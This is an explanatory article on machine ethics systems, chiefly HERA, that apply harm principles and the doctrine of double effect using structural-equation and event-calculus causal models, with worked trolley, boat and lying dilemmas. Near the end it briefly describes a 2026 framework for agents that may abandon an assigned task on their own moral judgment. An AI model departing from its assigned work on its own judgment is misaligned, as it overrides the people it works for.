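# Harm principles in machine ethics systems that reason with causal models

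## Harm principles, causal models and the event calculus

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that builds programs to sort actions into permissible and impermissible ones. Some of these programs use causal reasoning. A person describes a situation in a formal language, and the program computes what each available action would cause, then applies a moral rule such as "do no harm" to the result. These programs are small pieces of logic rather than systems trained on data, and their builders have tried them mostly on thought experiments from moral philosophy.

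To apply a rule against causing harm, a system must first determine what an action causes, but no definition of causation is generally accepted. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, revises an influential definition and admits that he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. Builders therefore have to choose a definition, and their choice determines some of the system's moral verdicts.

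### The moral principles

The do-no-harm principle, the simplest of the rules, permits an action only if it causes no harm. In its standard form, it always permits inaction. It does not weigh harms against benefits, so a single injury rules out an action that would save many lives. A looser variant, the do-no-instrumental-harm principle, allows harm as a side effect but not as a means to the agent's goal.

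The principle of double effect is older and more elaborate. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who discussed a case of self-defence in which one act both saves the defender's life and kills the attacker, while the defender intends only the saving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reproduces a later formulation by Joseph Mangan (1949). In his version an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if it meets four conditions:

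1. The act is good, or at least indifferent, in itself.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

All four conditions must hold at once. For example, a doctor may not give a patient a lethal dose of morphine for the pain of kidney stones, even if the doctor foresees the death without intending it, because relieving that pain is not a grave enough reason.

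Much of the debate about these principles concerns two cases that Judith Jarvis Thomson developed from examples by Philippa Foot. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. A bystander can throw a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, there is no switch, and the bystander is on a bridge above the track next to someone else. Pushing that person into the trolley's path would kill that person but stop the trolley and save the five.

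Many people accept throwing the switch but reject the push. The do-no-harm principle forbids both, since each kills someone. Double effect distinguishes between them. The death on the side track contributes nothing to the rescue, since the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty. On the bridge, the rescue depends on the collision that kills the one, so the push fails the third condition.

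The distinction between doing harm and allowing it is a separate matter. Someone who holds a man's head under water does harm, and someone who watches him drown allows it. The distinction does not depend on intention, because a person may deliberately let a child drown to inherit his fortune. On some accounts it does not depend on bodily movement either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives the examples of an actor who spoils a performance by not turning up, and of a benefactor who lets a child starve by ringing her attorney to cancel a payment.

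Philosophers disagree about whether the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters morally. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with a man who finds the cousin already under water and leaves him there, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Frances Kamm replies to a similar line of thought with a trolley case with five people on each track. If doing and allowing harm were morally equivalent, the bystander could either turn the trolley or not, yet it seems clear that he must leave it alone. Under the do-no-harm principle, the distinction does matter, since a bystander who lets the trolley kill five people satisfies the principle.

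### From a hand-written model to a verdict

The programs follow the same steps, starting with a model that a person writes by hand. The model specifies the available actions, the outcomes that matter, how good or bad those outcomes are, and how they depend on the actions. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, by Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, describes HERA, a software library of this kind. Its causal model of the switch case reduces to two rules: the one person dies if the bystander throws the switch, and the five die if he does not.

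A causal test then identifies what the action causes. The program checks those effects against the chosen principle and returns a verdict. Because the principle is separate from the model, the same description of the switch case can be used with double effect, utilitarianism and other principles.

Some programs have had no causal test. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, criticise an earlier system by Pereira and Saptawijaya in which the rule for the footbridge case already labelled the killing as intentional. The system forbade the push only because Pereira and Saptawijaya had written the answer into the description of the case, and each new case needed a new program.

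Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, describe two further shortcuts. Some modellers make the death an intrinsic effect of throwing the switch, which treats the act like shooting someone. Others compare the world before and after the action and hold the agent responsible for every difference. If a hitman shoots one of the people before the trolley changes track, these modellers would hold the bystander responsible for the shooting.

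Even when the model and the test are settled, the way a builder words the principle can affect the result. Berreby and colleagues require the good effect to be at least equivalent to the bad one. In HERA, Lindner and colleagues require the values of the action's direct consequences to add up to more than zero. Suppose there is one person on each track, and a death counts as −1 and a survival as +1. Throwing the switch satisfies Berreby and colleagues' proportionality condition, because it saves as many people as it kills, but fails HERA's, because the values add up to zero.

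### Structural equations and the but-for test

Many of the causal tests use structural equations. A structural equation is a rule that fixes the value of one variable from the values of the variables it depends on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the idea with two children and a window. Let S be 1 if Suzy throws a rock and 0 if she does not, let B be the same for Billy, and let W be 1 if the window shatters. The equation is

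W = max(B, S),

so the window shatters if at least one of them throws. Suppose that Suzy throws and Billy does not. Then S = 1 and B = 0, and the equation gives W = 1.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, replacing that variable's equation if it has one and leaving every other equation unchanged. To find out what would have happened without Suzy's throw, one sets S to 0 and solves again, which gives W = max(0, 0) = 0, so the window survives. Changes pass only from causes to effects. Boarding up the window sets W to 0 but leaves S at 1, because Suzy still threw.

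Interventions make precise an old test of causation that lawyers also use, the but-for test. A but-for cause is something without which the effect would not have occurred. In the notation of structural equations, X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y if both hold in the actual situation and setting X to some other value x′ changes the value of Y. Suzy's throw is a but-for cause of the window breaking, since setting S to 0 changes W, but Billy's standing still is not, since the window breaks whether B is 0 or 1.

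The but-for test does not distinguish between acts and omissions. If a neighbour breaks a promise to water the houseplants and they die, the omission caused their death, because they would have lived had the neighbour watered them. Likewise, not throwing the switch is a but-for cause of the five deaths. A program that combines this test with the do-no-harm principle would therefore forbid both throwing the switch and leaving it alone, unless its builder makes special provision for inaction. Lindner and colleagues do so by giving refraining its own variable, on which no death depends.

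### Overdetermination and preemption

The but-for test has two well-known failures. One is overdetermination, where two or more factors each suffice for the same effect, so removing one leaves the effect in place. In Halpern's example, lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a lit match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Removing just one would not have prevented the fire, so neither is a but-for cause, even though the two plainly started it. If the forest had needed both to catch fire, each would have been a but-for cause.

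The other failure is preemption, where one factor brings about an effect that a backup would otherwise have brought about. Billy now lets Suzy go first and throws only if she does not, which adds the equation B = 1 − S. Suzy throws, Billy does not, and the window breaks. Setting S to 0 makes B equal to 1, so W is still 1. Suzy's throw therefore fails the but-for test, even though hers was the only rock thrown.

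Both failures affect harm principles. The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder imagines an SS officer, Franz, who tortures someone to death while his colleague Hans is ready to do exactly the same. Without Franz, the victim would still have died, so a do-no-harm principle that relies on the but-for test would not count the death as a harm Franz caused.

Sarmiento and colleagues have a less lurid pair of cases. A village takes its drinking water from a river, and two factories upstream, one for loudspeakers and one for life-saving medicines, can each discharge enough waste to put the water beyond treatment. If both start production at the same moment, neither launch is a but-for cause of the village's losing its water, and each factory's automated manager could pass as harmless. If the loudspeaker factory starts a few hours earlier, its waste does the damage and preempts the other's. (Sarmiento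 and colleagues follow the legal scholar Richard Wright, who counts preemption as a kind of overdetermination; most philosophers keep the two apart.)

Halpern repairs the test by allowing other variables to be held fixed at their actual values. Billy did not throw, so B stays at 0 when S changes from 1 to 0. The window then does not break, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Holding variables fixed does not help with the forest fire, where both the lightning and the match were present. Together they form a cause, and each is only part of it. The ACE system instead uses Wright's NESS test, under which a factor is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect.

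These tests apply to a model of the situation, and a different choice of variables can reverse the result. Suppose both children throw and Suzy's rock arrives first. With only the three variables S, B and W, the model has the same form as the forest fire model, and nothing in it distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's. Halpern adds one variable for whether Suzy's rock hits and another for whether Billy's does, and in the larger model only Suzy's throw is a cause. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, consider this dependence on the model a merit, because it turns disagreements about causes into disagreements about which model represents the situation better. In machine ethics, it also gives the person who writes the model considerable influence over the verdict.

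### The event calculus and answer set programming

Structural equations need not mention time, whereas the event calculus is a logic of events that start and end properties of the world, called fluents, over time. Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced it in 1986. Shanahan's *The Event Calculus Explained* describes how the user specifies which events happen when and what each event does, and the logic derives what is true at each time. An event initiates a fluent if the fluent starts to hold after the event, and terminates it if the fluent stops holding after the event.

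The difficulty lies in everything that an event leaves alone. Shanahan takes the case of someone who loads a gun, sneezes and then shoots. Logic alone does not yield the victim's death, because nobody has stated that a sneeze does not unload a gun, and to list every such non-effect would be hopeless. The event calculus relies on inertia instead, the assumption that a property persists until an event changes it. A trolley switch shows the mechanism at work:

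| Time | What holds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The switch points to the main track | The bystander throws the switch |
| 1 | The switch points to the side track | Nothing |
| 2 | The switch points to the side track | The trolley arrives and turns off |

Throwing the switch at time 0 terminates the fluent "points to the main track" and initiates "points to the side track". The new fluent holds only after the event, so it is first true at time 1. No event affects the switch at time 1, so by inertia it still points to the side track at time 2, when the trolley arrives. The arrival is an exogenous event, a change that happens without the agent acting.

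Berreby and colleagues call such changes automatic events and let them occur whenever their preconditions hold. They also exempt the train's position from inertia, since a moving train occupies each section of track for only one time point. In their version of the switch case, the agent acts at time 0, the train runs along the side track, and it hits the one person at time 4. Until then, the person's status as alive persists by inertia.

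They prefer this formalism to structural equations because it distinguishes events from states, and therefore acts from omissions. It also gives the right result in the case where Billy waits. Under their definition, a fluent is a consequence of the event that actually initiated it, regardless of what another event would have done without it, so Suzy broke the window. However, HERA's separate variable for refraining shows that a modeller can also distinguish acting from refraining with structural equations.

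Several of the programs run on an answer set solver. The solver takes facts and if-then rules and returns the sets of facts, called answer sets, that are consistent with the rules and supported by them. When Berreby and colleagues let the agent either throw the switch or push someone, and add a rule that excludes impermissible actions, only one answer set remains, in which the agent throws the switch.

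### The systems, 2007 to 2022

Pereira and Saptawijaya published their trolley programs in 2007, and Berreby and colleagues published their answer set system in 2015. Further versions of that system in 2017, 2018 and 2021 led to ACE (action, causality, ethics), the framework in which Sarmiento and colleagues placed their causal test in 2022. HERA dates from 2017 and gained a Kantian principle in 2018. An extension of HERA evaluates whole plans instead of single actions. In 2017, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord formalised double effect in the deontic cognitive event calculus, which adds operators for belief, intention and obligation to the event calculus. Other logic programs determine whether a harm is a means by testing counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise).

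These systems differ in their causation tests, their defaults and their test cases. A but-for test and a NESS test can give opposite answers about the two factories. The default is the state or behaviour against which a system compares an action's effects, and it determines whether a bystander who stands still has done anything. The test cases limit what can be concluded from a correct verdict. Sarmiento and colleagues point out that thought experiments such as the trolley problem involve very few factors, outcomes that are certain and a handful of possible actions, so a program with a crude notion of cause, or none, can still get them right.

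## HERA: judging single actions with Boolean causal models

HERA, short for hybrid ethical reasoning agents, judges one action at a time. Felix Lindner and Bernhard Nebel at the University of Freiburg and Martin Mose Bentzen at the Technical University of Denmark built it as a library for robots. Lindner and colleagues expect an action permitted by several of HERA's moral principles to be acceptable to more people. When the principles conflict, the robot can hesitate or ask a person what to do.

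HERA's definitions are short enough to check by hand. Checking them confirms most of the published verdicts, but a few depend on a mistake in a definition or on the particular way an equation is written.

### The causal agency model

HERA's input is a causal agency model, which has six parts, written (A, C, F, I, u, W):

- A is the set of actions, one of which is usually refraining.
- C is the set of possible consequences, such as a death.
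- F contains a structural equation for each consequence.
- I lists, for each action, what the agent intends in performing it.
- u assigns utilities, which are whole numbers, to actions and consequences.
- W is the set of options. Each option makes exactly one action true and the others false.

All the variables are Boolean, so each is either true or false. A variable and its negation are both called literals, and each can have its own utility. For example, a modeller can give "the five die" a utility of −5 and "the five do not die" a utility of +5. The utility of several literals together is the sum of their utilities.

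The equations cannot form a loop, so HERA can work out the consequences in order, first those that depend only on the actions, then those that depend on other consequences.

The modeller also specifies the agent's intentions. HERA does not check these against the agent's behaviour and imposes only some formal limits on them. The agent always intends the action itself, cannot intend both a fact and its opposite, and can intend only consequences that the action influences.

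### The but-for test in HERA

HERA uses the but-for test. Let M be the model and w the option that the agent chooses. Then y is a but-for cause of φ, written Causes(y, φ), if

M, w ⊨ y ∧ φ  and  M{¬y}, w ⊨ ¬φ.

Here ⊨ means "makes true", and M{¬y} is the model after an intervention that sets y to false. Lindner and colleagues mention that Halpern gives more elaborate definitions, but consider them irrelevant to their purposes.

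They state that every variable outside the intervention keeps its truth value. Taken literally, this would stop a change from spreading to its effects, so no action would ever cause a consequence. Their worked examples do recompute the effects, so the wording needs a charitable reading. Lindner and Möllney, in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, avoid the problem by replacing only one variable's equation.

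Intervening on one action does not change the values of the others. If the agent throws the switch, "refrain" is false, and setting "throw" to false does not make it true. HERA therefore compares throwing the switch with a situation in which the agent takes none of the options. This causes no problems as long as no equation contains "refrain".

### Double effect and do no harm as formulas

HERA's version of the principle of double effect has five conditions. In the formulas below, a is the action, each c is one of its direct consequences (those it causes), and I(c) means that the agent intends c.

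| | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u(a) ≥ 0 | The act itself is good or indifferent. |
| 2 | For every c: I(c) → u(c) ≥ 0 | The agent intends no bad consequence. |
| 3 | For some c: I(c) ∧ u(c) > 0 | The agent intends at least one good consequence. |
| 4 | For no pair c, d: Causes(c, d) ∧ u(c) < 0 ∧ u(d) > 0 | No bad consequence is a means to a good one. |
| 5 | u(all direct consequences together) > 0 | The good outweighs the bad. |

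Conditions 2 and 3 split Mangan's requirement about intention in two. The slides for the University of Edinburgh's class *Machine Ethics* merge them and list four conditions.

Condition 4 makes no exception for small harms or for harms that the victim would welcome. *A Formalization of Kant’s Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Bentzen and Lindner, 2017), which adds a Kantian principle to HERA, discusses someone who has a leg amputated to survive. The paper notes that double effect, strictly speaking, never allows a negative means to an end. HERA's double effect therefore forbids the amputation if losing the leg is a bad consequence and survival depends on it.

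Lindner and colleagues list a do-no-harm principle among those that HERA offers, but they do not define it. Lindner and Möllney supply the formula. An action a is permitted if and only if

for every consequence c: Bad(c) → ¬Causes(a, c).

In words, a causes none of the bad consequences. (Lindner and Möllney define Bad(p) as 0 < u(p), which is also their definition of Good(p). This must be a misprint for u(p) < 0.)

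Möllney (2019) gives an equivalent formula in her Freiburg bachelor's thesis, *Berechnung von Gründen unter verschiedenen ethischen Prinzipien*, requiring u(c) ≥ 0 for each direct consequence c. She also defines the do-no-instrumental-harm principle and notes that it is identical to condition 4 of double effect. Her deontological principle, which depends only on the value of the act, is identical to condition 1.

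HERA's remaining principles compare the options. The utilitarian principle permits an option if no alternative has a higher total utility. The Pareto principle permits an option unless another option dominates it. One option dominates another if it keeps all the other's good consequences, adds no bad ones, and improves on it in at least one respect.

### The switch, the boat and the lie

Lindner and colleagues test their principles on three dilemmas. The first is the switch case. In the second, an overloaded boat is about to sink, and the crew can save three people by throwing the biggest person into the sea. In the third, a care robot tries to motivate the elderly Mr Smith to exercise by falsely telling him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails.

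| Dilemma | Structural equations | Utilities | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | one dies := throw; five die := ¬throw | one dies −1, one lives +1; five die −5, five live +5 | The five live |
| Boat | boat sinks := ¬toss; big person dies := toss ∨ boat sinks; three die := boat sinks | big person dies −1, lives +1; three die −3, three live +3 | The three live |
| Lie | false belief := lie; motivated := false belief; exercises := motivated; healthy := exercises | false belief −1; healthy +5, unhealthy −5 | Mr Smith is healthy |

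":=" means that the left side is true exactly when the right side is, ¬ means "not", and ∨ means "or". The big person dies under both options, either alone in the sea or with everyone else.

The verdicts in the first three columns of the next table come from Lindner and colleagues. The last column applies Lindner and Möllney's do-no-harm formula to the same models.

| Option | Utilitarian | Double effect | Pareto | Do no harm |
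|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Leave the switch | Forbidden | Not applicable | Permitted | Permitted |
| Toss the big person | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Keep everyone aboard | Forbidden | Not applicable | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Lie | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Do not lie | Forbidden | Not applicable | Permitted | Permitted |

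The utilitarian verdicts come from adding up the utilities of each option's consequences. Throwing the switch gives −1 + 5 = 4, and leaving it gives 1 − 5 = −4. Tossing the big person gives −1 + 3 = 2, and keeping everyone aboard gives −1 − 3 = −4. Lying gives −1 + 5 = 4, and not lying gives −5 because Mr Smith remains unhealthy.

Under the Pareto principle, neither option dominates in the switch case, because each kills someone the other spares. In the boat case, throwing the big person overboard dominates, because it saves the three others and its only bad consequence, the big person's death, would happen anyway.

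Throwing the switch satisfies all five conditions of double effect. The act has no utility of its own, so it counts as indifferent. The agent intends the survival of the five, which is good, and does not intend the death of the one. The death is also not a means to saving the five, because "five die" remains false if an intervention sets "one dies" to false while the agent still throws the switch. The total utility is 4, which is positive.

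Lying satisfies four of the five conditions but fails condition 4. The lie itself is indifferent, the robot intends Mr Smith's health and not his false belief, and the utilities sum to −1 + 5 = 4. Condition 4 fails because if "false belief" is set to false while the robot still lies, Mr Smith is not motivated, does not exercise and is not healthy. The false belief is therefore a but-for cause of his health. Because the belief has negative utility and his health has positive utility, the robot has used a bad means to a good end.

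A modeller who thinks that lying is wrong in itself can attach the −1 to the act instead of to the belief. Double effect still forbids the lie, but now because of condition 1. The do-no-harm principle now permits the lie, because its formula covers only consequences and none of them is bad any more. Möllney's own model of the dilemma attaches the −1 to the act, and under her do-no-harm formula the robot may lie.

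### How an equation can decide the verdict

In the boat case, even the do-no-harm principle permits throwing a big person into the sea, because it uses the but-for test of causation. If an intervention sets "toss" to false, the boat sinks and the big person drowns with the others, so the toss is not a but-for cause of the death. Causation tests that handle preemption can count the toss as a cause, which would reverse the do-no-harm verdict.

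Lindner and colleagues use the same observation, that the toss does not cause the death, to explain why double effect permits the toss even though it may seem to violate condition 4. This explanation is unnecessary under their formula. Condition 4 depends on whether the death causes the rescue, and it does not, because the three survive if the boat stays afloat, whether or not the big person dies. Even if the toss did count as a cause of the death, the sum would be −1 + 3 = 2, and double effect would still permit the toss.

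Möllney models another case with victims who die under both options. Terrorists have hijacked an aeroplane with 100 passengers and threaten to fly it into a building with 500 people inside. The government can shoot it down over a desert. Her equations are:

- passengers die := shoot ∨ refrain
- building destroyed := ¬shoot
- people in the building die := ¬shoot

The first equation gives the right outcome for both options, but it includes "refrain". If the government shoots, "refrain" is false, so setting "shoot" to false leaves both actions false, and the passengers live. HERA's but-for test therefore counts the shooting as a cause of their deaths, and the do-no-harm principle forbids it. By the same calculation, refraining also counts as a cause of their deaths, so the principle forbids both options. This conflicts with Lindner and Möllney's claim that refraining never appears in an equation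 and so never causes anything.

The boat model avoids the problem because its equations refer only to "toss" and "not toss". The aeroplane model would avoid it too if its equation were "passengers die := shoot ∨ ¬shoot", and nothing in the story favours one version over the other. With this equation, the passengers would still die whichever option the government chose, but neither option would count as a cause, and the do-no-harm principle would permit both.

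Something similar can happen to condition 4. In Möllney's model of the footbridge case, the man's death depends on the push, and the survival of the five depends on his death:

- man dies := push
- five live := man dies

Setting "man dies" to false means that the five do not live, so the death is a means and double effect forbids the push. But the body stops the trolley whether or not the man dies. A more detailed model would include the collision:

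- collision := push
- man dies := collision
- five live := collision

Now the five live even if an intervention keeps the man alive, so his death is a side effect. The utilities still sum to −1 + 5 = 4, and double effect permits the push. To restore the usual verdict, the modeller would have to give the collision itself a negative utility. Philosophers who defend double effect have the same difficulty explaining why an agent who intends the collision also intends the death.

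Lindner and Möllney acknowledge this dependence, noting that their deontological principle permits pulling the lever in the trolley problem, although many textbooks claim that deontology forbids it. A modeller can reproduce the textbook verdict by assigning a negative utility to pulling the lever. They write that this is justified for someone who regards pulling the lever and causing the death as the same thing.

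A later tool makes the choice of how to describe an action explicit. *Terminological reasoning about actions in action plans*, which implements an approach that Lindner presented in 2020, lets a user describe the same action as pulling the lever, killing one person or rescuing five, and the verdict can differ between descriptions.

### Rescues as consequences

Condition 5 adds up the utilities of an action's direct consequences, which Lindner and colleagues define as the variables that the action causes. In the switch model, throwing the switch makes "one dies" true and "five die" false. The rescue is therefore a negated literal, which the definition leaves out.

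Without the rescue, the sum for throwing the switch is −1 instead of 4, so condition 5 fails. Condition 3 fails too, because the good that the agent intends is no longer among the direct consequences. The same two conditions fail in the boat case, because tossing the big person causes none of the three variables to be true, which leaves nothing to add up and nothing good to intend. Taken literally, the definition makes double effect forbid all three acts, although the published table permits two of them.

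The obvious repair is to admit negated literals as well as variables. The but-for definition already allows them because its φ can be any formula, and Möllney includes them without comment when she calculates −1 + 5 = 4 for the switch case. Lindner and Möllney's do-no-harm formula also covers both deaths and survivals. Bentzen and Lindner, however, repeat the definition that admits only variables.

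A modeller could avoid the problem by replacing the variable "five die" with "five live", as Möllney does in the footbridge case. Throwing the switch would then make "five live" true, and the original definition would give the sum of 4. Under that definition, whether double effect permits the act depends on whether the modeller names the variable after the deaths or the survivals.

### Does double effect permit refraining?

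In their table, Lindner and colleagues mark the principle of double effect as "not applicable" to refraining. They explain that refraining has no direct consequences in their models, so it makes no sense to apply the principle to it. However, they later write that double effect permits both throwing the switch and refraining, and that refraining from lying is permissible because it does not bring about anything.

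Möllney checks all five conditions for leaving the switch alone and reaches a third answer, that double effect forbids it. Condition 3 fails because the agent intends only to refrain and does not intend any good consequence. Condition 5 fails because one person lives and five die, which gives 1 − 5 = −4.

Her sum includes everything that is true when the agent refrains, although her definition, like HERA's, counts only what the action causes. This doesn't change the verdict, because refraining causes nothing and the correct sum, 0, is still not greater than 0.

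If HERA applies the formulas mechanically, double effect forbids refraining in every model where refraining causes nothing. In the lying dilemma, the robot would then be permitted neither to lie nor to refrain from lying. A verdict of "not applicable" avoids this result, but it leaves a robot that follows double effect without an answer about one of its two options. The do-no-harm principle doesn't have this gap, because an action that causes nothing causes no harm.

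### Extracting reasons for a verdict

At first, HERA could determine whether an action was permitted but could not give satisfactory reasons. Lindner and Möllney added a component that extracts reasons from the formula that expresses the ethical principle. They illustrate it with a symmetric trolley problem, with one person on the main track and one on the side track. Under the do-no-harm principle, pulling the lever is forbidden and refraining is permitted.

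For refraining, the do-no-harm formula expands into four statements, one for each death and each survival. Each has the form "if the outcome is bad, refraining does not cause it." Quoting all four would give a complete but clumsy explanation, so HERA searches for smaller parts of the formula.

A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the verdict whatever else is true. One sufficient reason why refraining is permissible is that it causes neither the death of person 1 nor the survival of person 2. Another is that it does not cause the death of person 1, and the survival of person 2 is not bad. HERA computes these reasons as the prime implicants of the formula. A solver lists every combination of facts that makes the formula true, a second program discards impossible combinations, such as those in which something is both good and bad, and HERA then shortens the rest as far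 as it can.

A necessary reason is a minimal condition without which the verdict would have been different. If refraining had caused the death of person 1, it would have been forbidden, so the absence of that causal link is a necessary reason. Necessary reasons correspond to prime implicates, which HERA finds by computing the prime implicants of the negated formula and negating the results.

The best short explanations are often both. Lindner and Möllney borrow an idea from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who analysed a cause as an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient, or INUS for short. Mackie's idea is a close relative of the NESS test, but HERA applies it to the reasons for a verdict and still uses the but-for test for the deaths. It looks for necessary reasons that are contained in a sufficient reason, and for the symmetric case it finds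 exactly one:

"Refraining is permissible, because refraining does not cause the death of person 1."

For pulling the lever, it can cite either the badness of person 2's death or the fact that pulling causes it.

Overdetermination is a problem here too. Suppose that pulling the lever kills both people. Either death alone would be enough to forbid the act, so each death is a sufficient reason. The act would become permissible only if something about both deaths changed, so every necessary reason refers to both. No necessary reason is therefore contained in a sufficient one, and HERA has to fall back on the longer kinds of explanation.

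The procedure could also be slow. Explaining the do-no-harm verdict on refraining was quick, but explaining the double-effect verdict on it took several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer. Finding even one prime implicant is computationally hard, and there can be exponentially many.

Lindner and Möllney also doubt that reasons drawn from a principle are always the right ones to give. In Michael Stocker's example, someone visits a friend in hospital. The explanation "I visit you, because doing so does not cause harm" would be accurate under the do-no-harm principle, but the friend would expect to hear something about care.

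### Models with uncertain values

All the verdicts so far depend on the robot knowing the utilities. Lindner and colleagues relax this requirement with their doxastic causal agency model (doxastic means "concerning belief"), which is a collection of causal agency models, each with a probability.

In Armstrong's "cake or death" example, a robot can kill three people or bake them a cake, but does not know which of these is morally good. Four models cover the possible combinations of utilities, which are +3 or −3 for the deaths and +1 or −1 for the cake. The robot initially assigns all four models equal probability.

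The robot then learns by watching people. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to seeing someone praise a cake if cakes are good, and 0.2 if they are not. The same figures apply to people sanctioning something bad. After each observation, the robot multiplies the probability of each model by 0.8 or 0.2 and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| | Both bad | Only cakes good | Only deaths good | Both good |
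|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After someone praises a cake | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| After someone also sanctions a death | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

HERA calculates how confident the robot should be that an action is permissible by adding up the probabilities of the models in which the chosen principle permits it. In each cell of the next table, the first figure is for baking and the second is for killing.

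| | Utilitarian | Double effect | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| After someone praises a cake | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.90 / 0.60 |
| After someone also sanctions a death | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.96 / 0.36 |

The praise for the cake does not affect the utilitarian figures. A utilitarian robot has to pick the better option. If deaths are bad, baking is better even if cakes are also bad, since −1 is more than −3. If deaths are good, killing is better even if cakes are good too. The robot therefore learns nothing useful until it finds out whether deaths are good or bad. Lindner and colleagues regard this as an experimentally testable prediction about human utilitarians.

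Double effect judges each option separately, so the praise raises its figure for baking from 0.50 to 0.80. The do-no-harm formula would give the same numbers, because each option has only one consequence and do-no-harm forbids an option exactly when its consequence is bad. If both consequences are bad, both principles forbid both options.

The example also shows how much the moral principles depend on the utilities. If deaths count as good in the model, double effect permits killing three people, and the robot in the example still gives this a probability of 0.20 after both observations. Lindner and colleagues define a degree of belief in permissibility but don't say how high it must be before the robot may act. They also use the same causal structure in all four models and leave uncertainty about causes and intentions to future work.

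### The software and its upkeep

HERA's core is a model checker, a program that tests whether a formula is true in a given model. It returns a verdict and the conditions that the action meets or violates. In the Python version, each principle is a short class that builds its formula and passes it to the checker. Möllney writes her dilemmas as JSON text files that list the actions, equations, utilities and intentions by name.

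Lindner and colleagues connected the library to a robot head called IMMANUEL, which can explain, for example, that the principle of double effect forbids a lie because the lie would use a bad means. Kuhnert et al. (2017) also used the library's causal agency models to predict which dilemmas people find difficult.

The Edinburgh slides describe two implementations, one in Python and one in Prolog, a logic programming language. Both are on GitHub, where Lindner's project now maintains the library. The class used tutorials on causal agency models, Kantian models, plans and explanations. One of its examples is a rescue robot that must choose between two people at equal distances and may take so long to decide that it can save neither.

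Public releases of the Python package seem to have stopped in 2019. The *ethics* page on piwheels, a site that hosts Python packages for small computers, lists versions from 0.5.1 in April 2017 to 0.22.3 on 4 October 2019. The main repository may contain later changes that were never released. The Prolog version for plans was last updated on 2 January 2021, according to its GitHub page, *HERA tool for ethical evaluation and explanation of action plans*.

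HERA appears to have had no direct successor in 2025 or 2026. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) addresses a related problem without structural causal models. It presents a planning framework for agents that may depart from an assigned task if moral considerations justify it. It compares five designs, including a utilitarian agent that rescues more people but may abandon its task, and a norm-bound agent that never violates its norms but does not take unexpected chances to help. The agents repair their plans while carrying them out and compare alternative ways of doing a task. The paper suggests adding structural causal models as future work.

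## Judging whole plans: harm that skipping actions would have avoided

HERA judges one decision at a time, but a household robot usually carries out a sequence of actions that a planning program (a planner) puts together to reach a goal. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) extend HERA's principles to such sequences. They keep the idea behind the but-for test but consider every way of leaving out some of the plan's actions, instead of removing a single action as HERA does.

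### Why judging single actions is not enough

Suppose a robot can clean a corridor only by stacking boxes in front of the fire exit for a few minutes. Blocking the exit is harmful, so a do-no-harm principle that judged each action separately would forbid it, even though the robot later removes the boxes. Lindner and colleagues similarly point out that a utilitarian who judged each action separately could never lower utility temporarily, even if that was necessary for a much better result later.

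Judging each action separately can also be too lenient. Pouring either bleach or ammonia into an empty bucket hurts nobody, but a plan that pours in both fills the room with toxic gas.

### Facts, actions and timed events

Lindner and colleagues start from a standard planning language called SAS+. A SAS+ task has variables, each with a finite list of possible values. A fact gives one variable a value, such as "lever = left", and a state gives every variable a value. The task also specifies an initial state, a goal (the facts that the agent wants to be true at the end) and the available actions.

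Each action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which may depend on the current state. An action changes only the facts listed in its effects. The empty action has no precondition and no effects. It represents doing nothing for one time step and is the default for comparison when a plan is judged under the do-no-harm principle.

Lindner and colleagues extend this language with exogenous events, which happen automatically at fixed times if their preconditions hold. They pad short plans with empty actions until the last of these events, so that no plan looks harmless merely because it ends before the trolley arrives.

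Their model of the switch case has four variables: the one man, the five men, the trolley and the lever. At first everyone is alive, the trolley is at its starting point, and the lever points to the right track, where the five are. The goal is that the five are alive. Two things can change the state:

- *Pull* is the bystander's only action apart from the empty one. It moves the lever to the other side.
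- *Advance* is an exogenous event at times 1 and 2. It moves a trolley at the starting point onto the track that the lever selects. If the trolley is already on the left track, it kills the one man, and if it is on the right track, it kills the five.

If the bystander pulls the lever at time 0, the trolley moves onto the left track at time 1 and kills the one man at time 2. Pulling it at time 1 is too late, because the trolley has already passed the switch.

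Actions and facts have separate utilities, as in HERA, so a modeller can call an action bad in itself even if all its effects are good. The value of a plan is the sum of the utilities of the facts in its final state. In the switch case, pulling the lever totals 4 and doing nothing totals −4, the same as in HERA. Harm during the plan affects the sum only if the modeller adds a fact that records it and still holds in the final state.

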